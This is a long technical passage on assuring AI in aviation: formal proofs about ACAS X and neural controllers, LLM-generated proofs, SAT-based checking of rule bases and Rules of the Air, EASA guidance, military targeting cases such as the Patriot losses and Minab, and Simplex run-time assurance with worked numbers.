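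Finding a certificate is much harder for a real aircraft. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a common approach in which the certificate is a neural network. A learner trains the controller and the certificate together, and a verifier looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions. Any such state goes into the training data, and the process repeats until the verifier proves that the conditions hold or time runs out. The proof does not depend on how well the training went, because the verifier checks the finished certificate.

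As with the ACAS X tables, each additional variable multiplies the work of a check that relies on a grid.

### A theorem about ACAS X

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved general theorems about vertical collision-avoidance advice. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

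The ACAS X table was far too large to include in the proof. The researchers instead worked out where an intruder can be if a given piece of advice is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision. Suppose the advice is to climb at a rate of at least w, the aircraft is climbing at v, and the pilot accelerates at a or more. After t seconds the aircraft has climbed at least

vt + at²/2 while it is still accelerating, and
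wt − (w − v)²/2a after that.

An aircraft is in level flight when its pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 ft/s), and it accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity. It reaches the required rate in about three seconds and has climbed at least 461 feet after 20 seconds. If a level intruder needs 20 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally, the advice is safe as long as the intruder started less than 361 feet higher, because the aircraft will by then be more than 100 feet above it. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, that limit falls to 236 feet.

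The theorems keep the speeds, accelerations and delays as symbols, so they also apply to later versions of ACAS X. They assume that the aircraft do not turn and that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant.

Jeannin and colleagues then checked the table's advice against the theorems in 648 billion stored states, which took ten computers about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but some other advice passed. When they required the first advice to be safe without later correction, about 15 billion of 196 billion states were counterexamples. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X often waits before giving disruptive advice and corrects itself later. A second theorem allowed for one correction, and the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million of the full 648 billion states, depending on the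 assumed delays and accelerations. Some of these may also be harmless, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

One counterexample to the first theorem shows a real fault. The intruder is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 25 ft/s, while the protected aircraft climbs at 33 ft/s. If neither changes course, the protected aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder in 20 seconds. ACAS X advises it not to climb. If the pilot levels off and receives no further advice, the two aircraft pass about 30 feet apart. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

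The comparison assumed perfect sensors and covered only the stored states, although ACAS X interpolates between them. But the theorems do not depend on how a system chooses its advice, so engineers could check a neural network against the same conditions.

### Flight-control results in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify closed loops. In its 2026 category for neural controllers, four tools attempted twelve problems, five of which involved aircraft or spacecraft.

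| Problem | State variables | Time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found violations |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Three tools proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advice | 10 s | Proved for slow initial descents, violated for fast ones |

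These problems are still small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, and the aeroplane has a mass of one unit and no separate model of aerodynamic forces. The competition reused its 2025 problems, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems barely changed, although one tool became several times faster.

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a solution to this nonlinear requirement. The size of the starting region also matters. A third tool could prove the quadrotor property only when each variable's starting range was made a hundredth as wide.

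The collision-avoidance violations are not near mid-air collisions. The requirement forbids the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically during the first ten seconds, but they stay horizontally separated for the first 25. The proofs are limited because the tools fixed how the pilot would choose an acceleration instead of covering every permitted choice.

### Does the proof apply to the real aircraft?

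These results all rely on equations that only approximate how a real aircraft behaves. Gusts push it off course, ice changes its lift, and pilots vary in how they respond. This mismatch weakens proofs of safety more than it weakens counterexamples. Bak and Tran found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors and instant compliance, which is more worrying because engineers would expect the system to be safe at least under those conditions.

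Engineers can build error margins into the proof to allow for differences between the model and real flight. They can measure in flight how far pilots and aircraft depart from the model, then prove safety for every departure up to a larger limit. The vertical system shows that this can work, with a margin of about 40% on the pilot's acceleration. The horizontal system's margin of 0.2 degrees per second is too small to cover an intruder making an ordinary turn. Wider margins can also make a system alert more often, and beyond some limit no controller can meet them. Julian and Kochenderfer note that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the protected aircraft.

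The other response is to check during flight whether the proof still applies. If the proof assumes that accelerations stay within a certain range, the aircraft can measure them and raise an alarm when they fall outside it. Henzinger and colleagues go further and verify the certificate itself during operation. Their monitor calculates which states the system could reach in the next few seconds and checks the certificate's conditions only there, which is far less work than checking every possible state. If it finds a possible violation, it warns early enough for a backup to take over.

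The monitor must detect danger early enough for the backup to act. If it observes the aircraft every 0.1 seconds and the backup needs two seconds to act, the monitor must look 2.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a satellite rendezvous task and found that it added little computation.

The monitor still needs a model to predict those few seconds. This assumes much less than trusting a model for a whole encounter, since an aircraft's position and speed cannot change much in two seconds. But an alarm helps only if a safe option remains. If an intruder turns unexpectedly at close range, the monitor may detect the turn too late to avoid a collision.

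### Proofs written by AI

The main drawback of machine-checked proof has long been the labour it requires. *PROMISE* (2026) gives the example of CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel with nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. For the ACAS X theorems, Jeannin and colleagues wrote instructions for the prover by hand and spent most of their effort simplifying formulas with up to 18 variables.

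AI can now do much of this work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model proposed proof steps, received the prover's output, summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. Within a limit of eight runs and 24 dollars in model fees, it proved all five of their control problems, one of which had reportedly taken an expert three days. The prover's own automation solved none. The problems include train braking and nuclear plant cooling. None involves an aircraft, but they combine decisions and motion in the same way as the ACAS X theorems.

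Proofs about avionics code also depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, because a faulty compiler can introduce errors into code already proved correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. The researchers gave guidance in ordinary language and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the formal proof.

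Whole systems were harder for AI to verify. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* reported a performance gap in real-world projects such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, and *PROMISE* drew a similar conclusion in April. Both papers predate the current models, so they are a poor guide to what AI can prove now.

AI can also find the certificates. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had a model propose barrier and Lyapunov certificates for 105 problems and verified 81 of them. In one problem, the system starts within 0.6 units of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The model proposed

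B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative in the disc. Automatic solvers proved three of the four conditions, including one on the size of the control inputs. The fourth, that B increases everywhere on the circle, contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The AI then wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its third attempt succeeded, showing that B increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

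Cao and colleagues let the AI write the proof but not change the theorem, and they rejected any proof with gaps or extra axioms. An authority then has to trust only the proof checker, as with a network verifier that outputs its proofs. Automation also makes it easier for a team to redo a proof whenever the aircraft or the controller changes.

People still have to decide what to prove. In the ACAS X work, they set the pilot's delay and the size of the danger zone, and assumed that the intruder flies straight. An AI could now write much of that proof, but KeYmaera X would accept it even if those choices did not match real encounters.

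## Verifying rule bases and background knowledge

A theorem prover takes its assumptions about pilots and intruders as given. A reasoning system depends on far more assumptions, because every rule and every stored fact is one. Anyone judging such a system has three separate questions to settle:

- Are the rules consistent and complete? Consistent rules never give incompatible instructions in the same situation, and complete rules always give at least one.
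- Does the inference engine draw exactly the conclusions that follow from the rules and facts?
- Are the rules and facts true of the world?

Engineers can use formal proof to establish whether a rule base is consistent and whether the inference engine works correctly, because the rules and code are available to analyse. Proof cannot establish whether the background knowledge still matches the world, for example whether a runway is still as long as the database records.

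### Four faults in seven rules

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft applies these rules when it meets one other aircraft. They are a simplified version of real right-of-way rules, with faults added:

- If the other aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right.
- If the other aircraft is converging from the right, turn right to pass behind it.
- If terrain is close on the right, do not turn right.
- If the other aircraft is approaching head-on at night, turn right.
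- If the other aircraft must give way, this aircraft has priority.
- If this aircraft has priority, the other aircraft must give way.
- If this aircraft has priority, hold course.

Engineers can search for faults with a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula made of yes-or-no conditions and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. They write a formula that is true only where a fault occurs. To look for a conflict, they combine every condition that requires a right turn with the condition that forbids one:

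(head-on OR from the right OR (head-on AND night)) AND terrain on the right

The solver returns a conflict that occurs with head-on traffic and terrain on the right. If the engineers exclude that answer and run the solver again, it returns a second conflict, with traffic converging from the right and terrain on the right. Repairing only the head-on rule would have left this second conflict in the rule base.

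The engineers need to know whether a possible situation triggers both instructions. Asking a solver whether the rules as they stand can all be true together does not answer this, because they can all be true if head-on traffic never appears near terrain. Rushby (1988) warns in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, that consistency in a rule base differs from consistency in ordinary logic for this reason.

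To look for gaps, engineers ask the solver for an encounter in which no rule gives an instruction. It finds overtaking, which no rule covers, and traffic converging from the left, which the rule about holding course was supposed to cover. That rule applies only if the aircraft has priority, and the two rules about priority are circular. The aircraft can conclude that it has priority only if it has concluded that the other aircraft must give way, and vice versa. They can find such loops by drawing an arrow from each condition to the conclusion it supports and looking for a path that returns to its start.

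The night rule is redundant. To confirm this, the engineers ask the solver for a situation in which the night rule applies and the general head-on rule does not, and the solver proves that none exists. A redundant rule does no harm until someone changes the rule it duplicates. If an engineer adds a terrain exception to the head-on rule but not to the night rule, the aircraft will still turn towards terrain after dark.

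These rules depend on six yes-or-no conditions, which have 64 combinations, so a careful person could check them by hand. Thirty conditions have about 1.07 billion combinations. Trying them all at a thousand tests per second would take more than 12 days, and each extra condition would double the time. A solver rarely needs to try them all. Once it sets "terrain on the right" to no, the conflict formula is false whatever the other 29 conditions are, so it can discard half a billion cases at once. The problem is still NP-complete, like the verification of neural networks, but solvers routinely handle practical formulas with many thousands of conditions.

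### The repaired rules can still be wrong

Three rules are enough to replace the seven:

- If the other aircraft is head-on, converging from the right or being overtaken, and no terrain is close on the right, turn right.
- In the same encounters, if terrain is close on the right, climb.
- If the other aircraft is converging from the left, hold course.

The solver now proves that every encounter leads to exactly one instruction. But if the terrain database is missing a tall mast built last week, the aircraft could find no obstacle on the right, turn right and hit the mast, even though the rules are consistent and complete and the engine applied them correctly.

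A stored fact can also become outdated within seconds. If two aircraft are closing at 400 knots and the last position report is ten seconds old, they are about 6,750 feet closer than the report indicates.

The rules may also be wrong. Real right-of-way rules require powered aircraft to give way to balloons on either side. Under the repaired rules, the aircraft holds course towards a balloon on its left. The solver cannot find this mistake because the rules are complete only for the conditions they include, and aircraft type is not one of them.

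### What the early checkers found

Engineers began checking rule bases automatically in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies and governments were building expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's knowledge as rules. The early checkers compared rules in pairs and looked for matching conditions with contradictory conclusions. Rushby shows with an abstract example why this is not enough. These rules have much the same structure:

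- If there is icing or an engine fault, land soon.
- If there is an engine fault or a lost radio link, keep away from towns.
- To land soon, fly to the city airport.
- To keep away from towns, do not fly to the city airport.

In an example rule base, no two rules have the same condition and opposite conclusions, but an engine fault still leads to both flying to the city airport and avoiding it, as does icing together with a lost link. Rushby describes a method for finding such conflicts. Engineers trace each conclusion back to every combination of inputs that can lead to it, then use a solver to check whether the inputs for two incompatible conclusions can occur together.

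The same approach finds gaps at numerical limits. In one published rule base, a variable depended on a yes-or-no condition and a whole number. When the condition was false, the rules covered numbers below 6 and above 6, but not 6 itself. Rushby gave the rules to a theorem prover, which failed to prove that they covered every case. After he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover succeeded in a couple of seconds. A reviewer can easily miss this kind of gap, and random tests will seldom use exactly that number.

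The benefit of the checkers is less clear. Rushby reports a comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand, and a checker found seven problems in them. The system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of the power supply. The checker found no problems in these rules, and the system diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop. Rushby concludes that checkers treat the symptoms of unreliable rule bases, and that engineers should focus on building an underlying model and generate the rules from it.

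One comparison with 14 tests is weak evidence for that conclusion. The simulator and the model may also have shared assumptions about the power supply, which would have favoured the generated rules. Still, a model is easier to validate, because reviewers can judge whether a circuit diagram is right more easily than whether 110 separate rules describe the circuit correctly.

Rushby also complained that none of the checkers came with a formal definition of consistency or completeness. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) then developed a definition of consistency for expert systems. A report that a tool found no inconsistencies means little to an authority that doesn't know how the tool defines inconsistency.

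### Proving that the rules cannot cause a particular harm

Consistent rules can still be dangerous, so engineers also need to prove specific safety properties. Rushby demonstrates this with a textbook program that packs groceries into bags that break at 30 pounds. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds each, and medium and small items up to 2. The program treats a bag as full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items, so it could put 48 pounds of small items in one bag and break it.

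The proof starts with an empty bag, which is safe, and checks whether any rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one. Six large items or 12 medium ones weigh at most 24 pounds. But the rule for small items lets the program add a 2-pound item to a bag that already weighs 28 pounds, so the bag can break. Testing could not practically rule this out, because with six products and up to 100 items, there are nearly 8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders.

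The argument does not require a definition of good packing. Rushby proposes the same approach for software that plans how to load cargo aircraft. Verifiers can prove that the aircraft stays balanced while it drops cargo in flight, without having to specify the best loading plan.

### Does the engine apply the rules correctly?

Several rules may match the same situation, and engines differ in how they choose between them. With the original seven rules, an engine that uses the first matching rule turns towards the terrain. An engine that gives priority to prohibitions does not turn, but has no other instruction for avoiding the head-on traffic. Testing with either engine could hide the conflict, because each always produces the same answer. Rushby recommends a test mode in which the engine follows every matching rule, so that engineers can see all possible outcomes.

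Engines also differ in how they treat missing information. Many treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it, which is called the closed-world assumption. The aircraft in the mast example inferred that there was no terrain on the right only because it had no record of any. The assumption is reasonable for a list of an airline's own aircraft, which the airline can keep complete, but dangerous for a list of obstacles, which may be incomplete.

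Once engineers define how the engine should handle these cases, they can prove that it does so. The proof must show that the engine draws only conclusions that follow from the rules and facts, that it misses no such conclusion, and that it always finishes in time. The engine is ordinary software with a precise requirement, so DO-178C and DO-333 suit it well. One proof also covers any rule base written in the same language, whereas engineers must repeat the checks on the rules after every change.

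### Model checking against the Rules of the Air

A SAT solver in its basic use examines one situation at a time, but many aviation rules concern sequences of events, such as requesting clearance, receiving it and then taxiing. Model checking covers these by exploring every sequence of steps that a model of the program can take. If one breaks the requirement, the model checker returns it as a counterexample.

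Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied this to the part of an uncrewed aircraft's software that replaces the pilot's decisions. They chose three of Britain's Rules of the Air:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
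- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The model had separate components for decisions, navigation, sensing and air traffic control. The sensing component could report traffic at any moment, so the checker covered every order in which traffic reports, navigation messages and clearances could arrive. The model satisfied all three formal requirements.

Two of the original rules conflict when an aircraft meets head-on traffic near an aerodrome. Webster and colleagues resolved the conflict by requiring left turns only when no traffic is approaching. This exception is sensible because avoiding a collision matters more than following the traffic pattern. But the researchers added it themselves, so the proof shows that the software follows their interpretation of the rules, which an authority has to approve separately.

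The proof also depends on what the aircraft detects. The formal version of the head-on rule requires a right turn when the sensors report traffic. If the sensors miss an aircraft, the software does not command a turn but still satisfies the requirement.

The team then wrote a more capable version in Gwendolen, a language for programs known as rational agents. Such a program stores data called "beliefs" about its surroundings and "goals" to achieve, and uses both to choose among prepared plans. This agent had 44 plans, each of which runs when a given event occurs and given beliefs hold. Because the data are explicit, a model checker can show which beliefs were stored when the agent broke a rule, so engineers can tell whether the plan or the information was wrong.

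Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended this to 23 requirements in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Fifteen of them describe airmanship, the good judgement expected of a pilot, and came from interviews with experts. Model checking showed that one version of the agent broke a requirement, so the team traced the error, corrected it and repeated the check. They also ran the agent in a flight simulator, because a model checker's simplified model of the world may leave out something important.

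*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of programs that follow moral or legal rules, describes related work in which Dennis and colleagues checked how an autonomous aircraft makes ethical choices. The aircraft's agent compares its plans against a ranked list of ethical principles and, if every plan breaks one, chooses the plan that does the least serious wrong. Model checking can prove that the agent follows the ranking, but people have to decide the ranking.

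According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), checking an autonomous system against the Rules of the Air is necessary but not sufficient for certification, because human pilots must pass many tests besides the one on the rules.

### Rules that are hard to formalise

Webster and colleagues chose three rules from Britain's Rules of the Air, which were then about 15,000 words long. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) argues that formalising all of the rules would be impractical because some passages can be interpreted in several ways.

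Right-of-way rules require pilots to keep "well clear" of other aircraft. Pilots judge this by eye, but software needs numerical thresholds. DO-365, a US standard for equipment that lets uncrewed aircraft detect and avoid traffic, provides them. In cruise, an aircraft is no longer well clear if another is within 450 feet vertically and will pass within 4,000 feet horizontally in about 35 seconds or less. The standard allows smaller horizontal distances near airports, where the larger one would cause constant alerts. Both definitions depend on design decisions about acceptable risk, which cannot be derived from the words "well clear".

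Webster and colleagues faced the same problem when they proved that their agent always stays at least 500 feet from another aircraft. The separation rule forbids flying close enough to create a danger of collision but gives no distance, so they took 500 feet from a rule on low flying and assumed it was safe. That distance may not be safe in every encounter, even though the proof is valid for it. Two light aircraft meeting head-on, each at 100 knots, would close a 500-foot gap in about a second and a half, which leaves a pilot almost no time to react.

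A poor translation can change a rule's meaning. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) turns a safety code for model aircraft into a logic program. The code forbids flying in a "careless or reckless manner", but the program only checks whether the pilot has a previous violation on record. A careful pilot with an old violation therefore fails the check, while a reckless pilot with none passes. The code also requires a spotter "when appropriate" near crewed aircraft, but the program always requires one. A solver would not detect either error.

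Many rules also have unwritten exceptions. Webster and colleagues point out that "in situation A, do B" usually means "do B unless it would cause a serious problem". People apply the exception without thinking, but a program will not do so unless someone includes it. Nobody can be certain that a list of individual exceptions is complete. A general exception is safer, but the difficulty is then deciding what counts as a serious problem.

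Experts are an imperfect source of this missing knowledge. Rushby quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who observed that rules obtained by studying people are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. The developers of R1, an expert system that configured computers, found that their human evaluators disagreed about the right configurations. The developers used the last 10 orders received as test cases, many of which were trivial, and one of them later admitted that R1 was still "a very inexperienced configurer". Webster and colleagues obtained 15 useful airmanship requirements from interviews, but nothing shows that the list is complete.

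TEIRESIAS, an early program, helped experts notice omissions by comparing new rules with old ones. If every other medical rule that mentioned the same two measurements also mentioned the patient's age, the program prompted the expert to consider adding age to the new rule. The same check could work for aircraft, where an engineer should review a rule about turning that does not mention terrain if nearly all the others do. However, the check cannot find an exception that all the rules omit.

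### Facts that expire

Some facts are true when recorded but later become false. Navigation databases follow a 28-day update cycle, but a crane can appear the day after an update. Runway closures, weather and the positions of other aircraft change even faster.

Engineers can store a source, a date and a time limit with each fact. When the limit passes, the fact should become unknown, not false. The rules then need to cover missing information, for example by having the aircraft climb instead of turn when the terrain on the right is unknown. This makes checking harder, because 30 conditions that can be true, false or unknown have about 200 trillion combinations, compared with about a billion if they can only be true or false. A solver can still prove that no expired fact ever leads to a turn, but it cannot prove that a fact within its time limit is true. Someone also has to choose a limit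 that matches how quickly the world changes.

### Drafting the rules with language models

Writing formal rules used to take so much effort that formalising 15,000 words of regulation was hard to justify. Language models can now draft the rules quickly, so the main obstacles have become ambiguity and checking the drafts. If a model translates each rule correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a set of 200 rules will contain four wrong ones on average, and the chance that all 200 are right is less than 2%.

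A solver can find drafts that contradict each other, but it cannot detect a consistent draft that has the wrong meaning. It is more useful to reviewers if a second model or a person independently translates the same text. Engineers can then use the solver to search for a situation in which the two versions give different answers. For the model-aircraft code, it might return a flight near a crewed aircraft, in good visibility and without a spotter. An expert can decide which answer is right without reading any logic. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions share, which are likely to occur where the original text is misleading.

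### What EASA asks for

EASA calls reasoning systems logic- and knowledge-based (LKB) AI in Proposed Issue 03. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal's opening chapters introduce "LKB assurance" as a counterpart to learning assurance. An applicant must show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, and must define the system's operational design domain (ODD). The guidance also covers hybrid systems, which combine learned and reasoning components.

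These requirements rightly emphasize the knowledge instead of the code, but they are harder to interpret for rules than for data. A set of images is representative if it contains different cases in the right proportions, but proportions have no equivalent for a rule, which either applies to a situation or does not, however rare the situation is. For a knowledge base, it makes more sense to ask whether the test scenarios are representative and whether the rules cover rare cases.

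A solver can check the consistency of a rule base with yes-or-no conditions across every combination of those conditions. According to the same summary, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning or reasoning system because it has too many possible inputs. That is too pessimistic for these consistency checks, but correct for checking whether the rules match the world.

EASA's approach is less developed for knowledge-based systems than for machine learning. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their data and how well their models generalise, but not where their rules came from or when their facts expire. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA's first formal rule proposal covers only supervised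 and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will add knowledge-based and hybrid systems later.

An applicant can provide useful evidence by recording each rule's source, the solver's results for it and who approved its translation. For each fact, the applicant can record who maintains it, the maximum age allowed and what the system does without it.

### Rules of engagement and the law of war

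Rules of engagement tell armed forces when they may use force. Some parts are easy to formalise, such as a boundary on a map or a requirement for a commander's approval. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* distinguishes rules, which specify what a system may do in a given context, from constraints, which specify what must never happen. Constraints suit rules of engagement because engineers can check every proposed action against them, however the system generated it.

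*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For some kinds of engagement, the system could use force only if the separate legal checks of several designated officers all allowed it. The system could lose its authorisation if a learned component were changed without authorisation. The paper illustrates part of the proposal with a fictional search-and-rescue exercise and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, so it gives no evidence of how the clauses would work in combat.

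Several approvals add protection only if the checks are independent, as with duplicated flight computers. If two checks rely on the same outdated database entry, they will fail together.

The law of war is harder to formalise than a list of permissions. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, which a program can do only as well as it can classify what it detects. It also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no common unit for measuring the two. A programmer could set a maximum number of civilian deaths for each kind of target, but the program would then apply that number instead of a commander's judgement of the particular attack.

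Some legal provisions translate well into formal rules. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to presume that a school is not in military use if there is doubt. In a rule base, missing evidence of military use must therefore count in favour of the school. A careless programmer could reverse this presumption by allowing attacks on any building that no record identifies as civilian. A solver can find that mistake if engineers write the presumption as a requirement. But even a correct rule protects a school only if the stored facts identify the building as a school.

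### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The battery also received no reply from the aircraft's identification equipment, which the board thought had most likely lost power. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic, and they had about a minute to decide. The board also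 listed training, firing doctrine and rules of engagement as contributing factors. Accounts of the losses still differ on how much to blame the software and how much the way people used it.

As at Warsaw, a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the loss. A solver might have helped by checking whether a friendly aircraft on a normal approach could meet the criteria for a missile. Engineers would first have had to write down what a normal approach looks like and include the case in which the identification equipment fails.

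Rushby had discussed threat identification 15 years earlier. Nobody can write a complete specification for telling friend from enemy, but engineers can prove that a system follows limited rules, such as always treating an aircraft as hostile if its fire-control radar is locked on. The Tornado case shows the need for rules that prevent the system from treating a friendly aircraft as a threat. The two kinds of rule can conflict, since any rule that protects friendly aircraft may also delay the response to a real missile.

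### The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts of the dead differ.

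The causes of the strike on an Iranian school remain disputed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI-supported targeting system, had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline puts more of the blame on AI than the article does. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

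David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this is an informed opinion rather than a finding. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, says that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by late November.

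The Minab strike is relevant here because it reportedly involved outdated imagery. If an image predates a building's use as a school, a system may never apply a correct rule about protecting schools to that building. People who approve a strike provide an independent check only if they consult another source or can see how old the image is. The public accounts do not establish whether either was true at Minab. The strike is not evidence about rule checking, because those accounts do not describe Maven as a system of explicit rules.

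## Limiting a learned controller during flight

Proofs about networks and rule bases leave gaps because a verifier may run out of time on part of the input range, or an intruder modelled as flying straight may turn. Run-time assurance limits the harm that an unproved component can do. A trusted monitor watches the aircraft in flight and hands control to a simpler trusted controller when safety is threatened. The learned controller can therefore act only while the conditions for safety hold, though, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, this does not make it verifiable.

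### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts as an unverified primary controller, a monitor with a switch, and a verified backup controller. The design also needs a rule for when to return control to the primary controller.

| Part | Task | What the developer has to show |
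|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Flies the aircraft in normal conditions | It cannot disturb the other parts, for example by taking their processor time |
| Monitor | Checks whether the backup could still recover the aircraft | It always triggers before recovery becomes impossible |
| Switch | Connects one controller to the flight controls | It completes every change within a stated time |
| Backup controller | Brings the aircraft to a safe condition and keeps it there | It succeeds from every situation in which the monitor can trigger |
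| Return rule | Gives control back to the learned controller | The aircraft is far enough from danger for the monitor and backup to work again |

The requirements in the table do not include proof that the learned controller's commands are good. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without redoing the safety proof, as long as the other parts stay the same. The backup can be much simpler than the learned controller because it only has to keep the aircraft safe, not complete the mission.

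The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for this kind of design, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. F3269 calls the unproved part the complex function. The developer surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager, which checks the data the monitor uses. F3269 gives applicants and authorities common terms for the design, but the authority still decides whether the evidence for a particular aircraft is good enough.

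### Why the learned part can have a lower assurance level

With run-time assurance, the learned controller can cause an accident only if the protection around it also fails. When a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent parts, ARP4754B lets a developer assign level A to one part and a level as low as C to the other. The lower level has to match the worst effect an error in that part could have by itself. The monitor, switch and backup would be at level A and the network at level C, the highest level in the draft machine-learning standard.

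For a vertical collision-avoidance network, a monitor could test each advisory against the conditions that Jeannin and colleagues proved, and replace any that fails. The replacement could not come from the full ACAS X table, because an aircraft with enough memory to store the table does not need the network.

The calculated accident rate depends on whether the controller and its protection fail independently. Suppose the learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the protection fails to deal with one such command in a million. If the two failures are independent, the accident rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target for catastrophic failures. But if 1% of the dangerous commands come from a faulty altimeter whose readings also cause the monitor to fail, the rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times higher.

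*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an FAA-sponsored project, treats run-time assurance and planned responses to failures as ways to reduce risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. The project ended in September 2024, although the report is dated June 2026. An applicant can use the report to support a proposal for run-time assurance, but it does not offer a finished method of compliance.

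### Setting the trigger for a pull-up

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 m/s towards flat ground. The backup takes one second to respond and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 20 m/s². With v as the sink rate, t as the delay and a as the acceleration, the aircraft loses

vt + v²/2a = 50 + 62.5 = 112.5 m

before it stops descending. A monitor with perfect information could wait until the aircraft was 112.5 metres above the ground.

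A real monitor has to trigger earlier. If errors in the measured altitude and the terrain data could total 30 metres, the trigger height rises to 142.5 metres. Because the monitor also checks only at intervals, the timing rule that Henzinger and colleagues proved requires it to look two intervals further ahead than the backup needs. Checking every 0.1 seconds adds another 10 metres, which brings the trigger height to 152.5 metres.

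A further half-second of delay, perhaps because the aircraft first has to roll upright, adds 25 metres and brings the trigger height to 177.5 metres. Speed matters even more, because the second term grows with the square of the speed. At 100 m/s, the original 112.5 metres becomes 350 metres.

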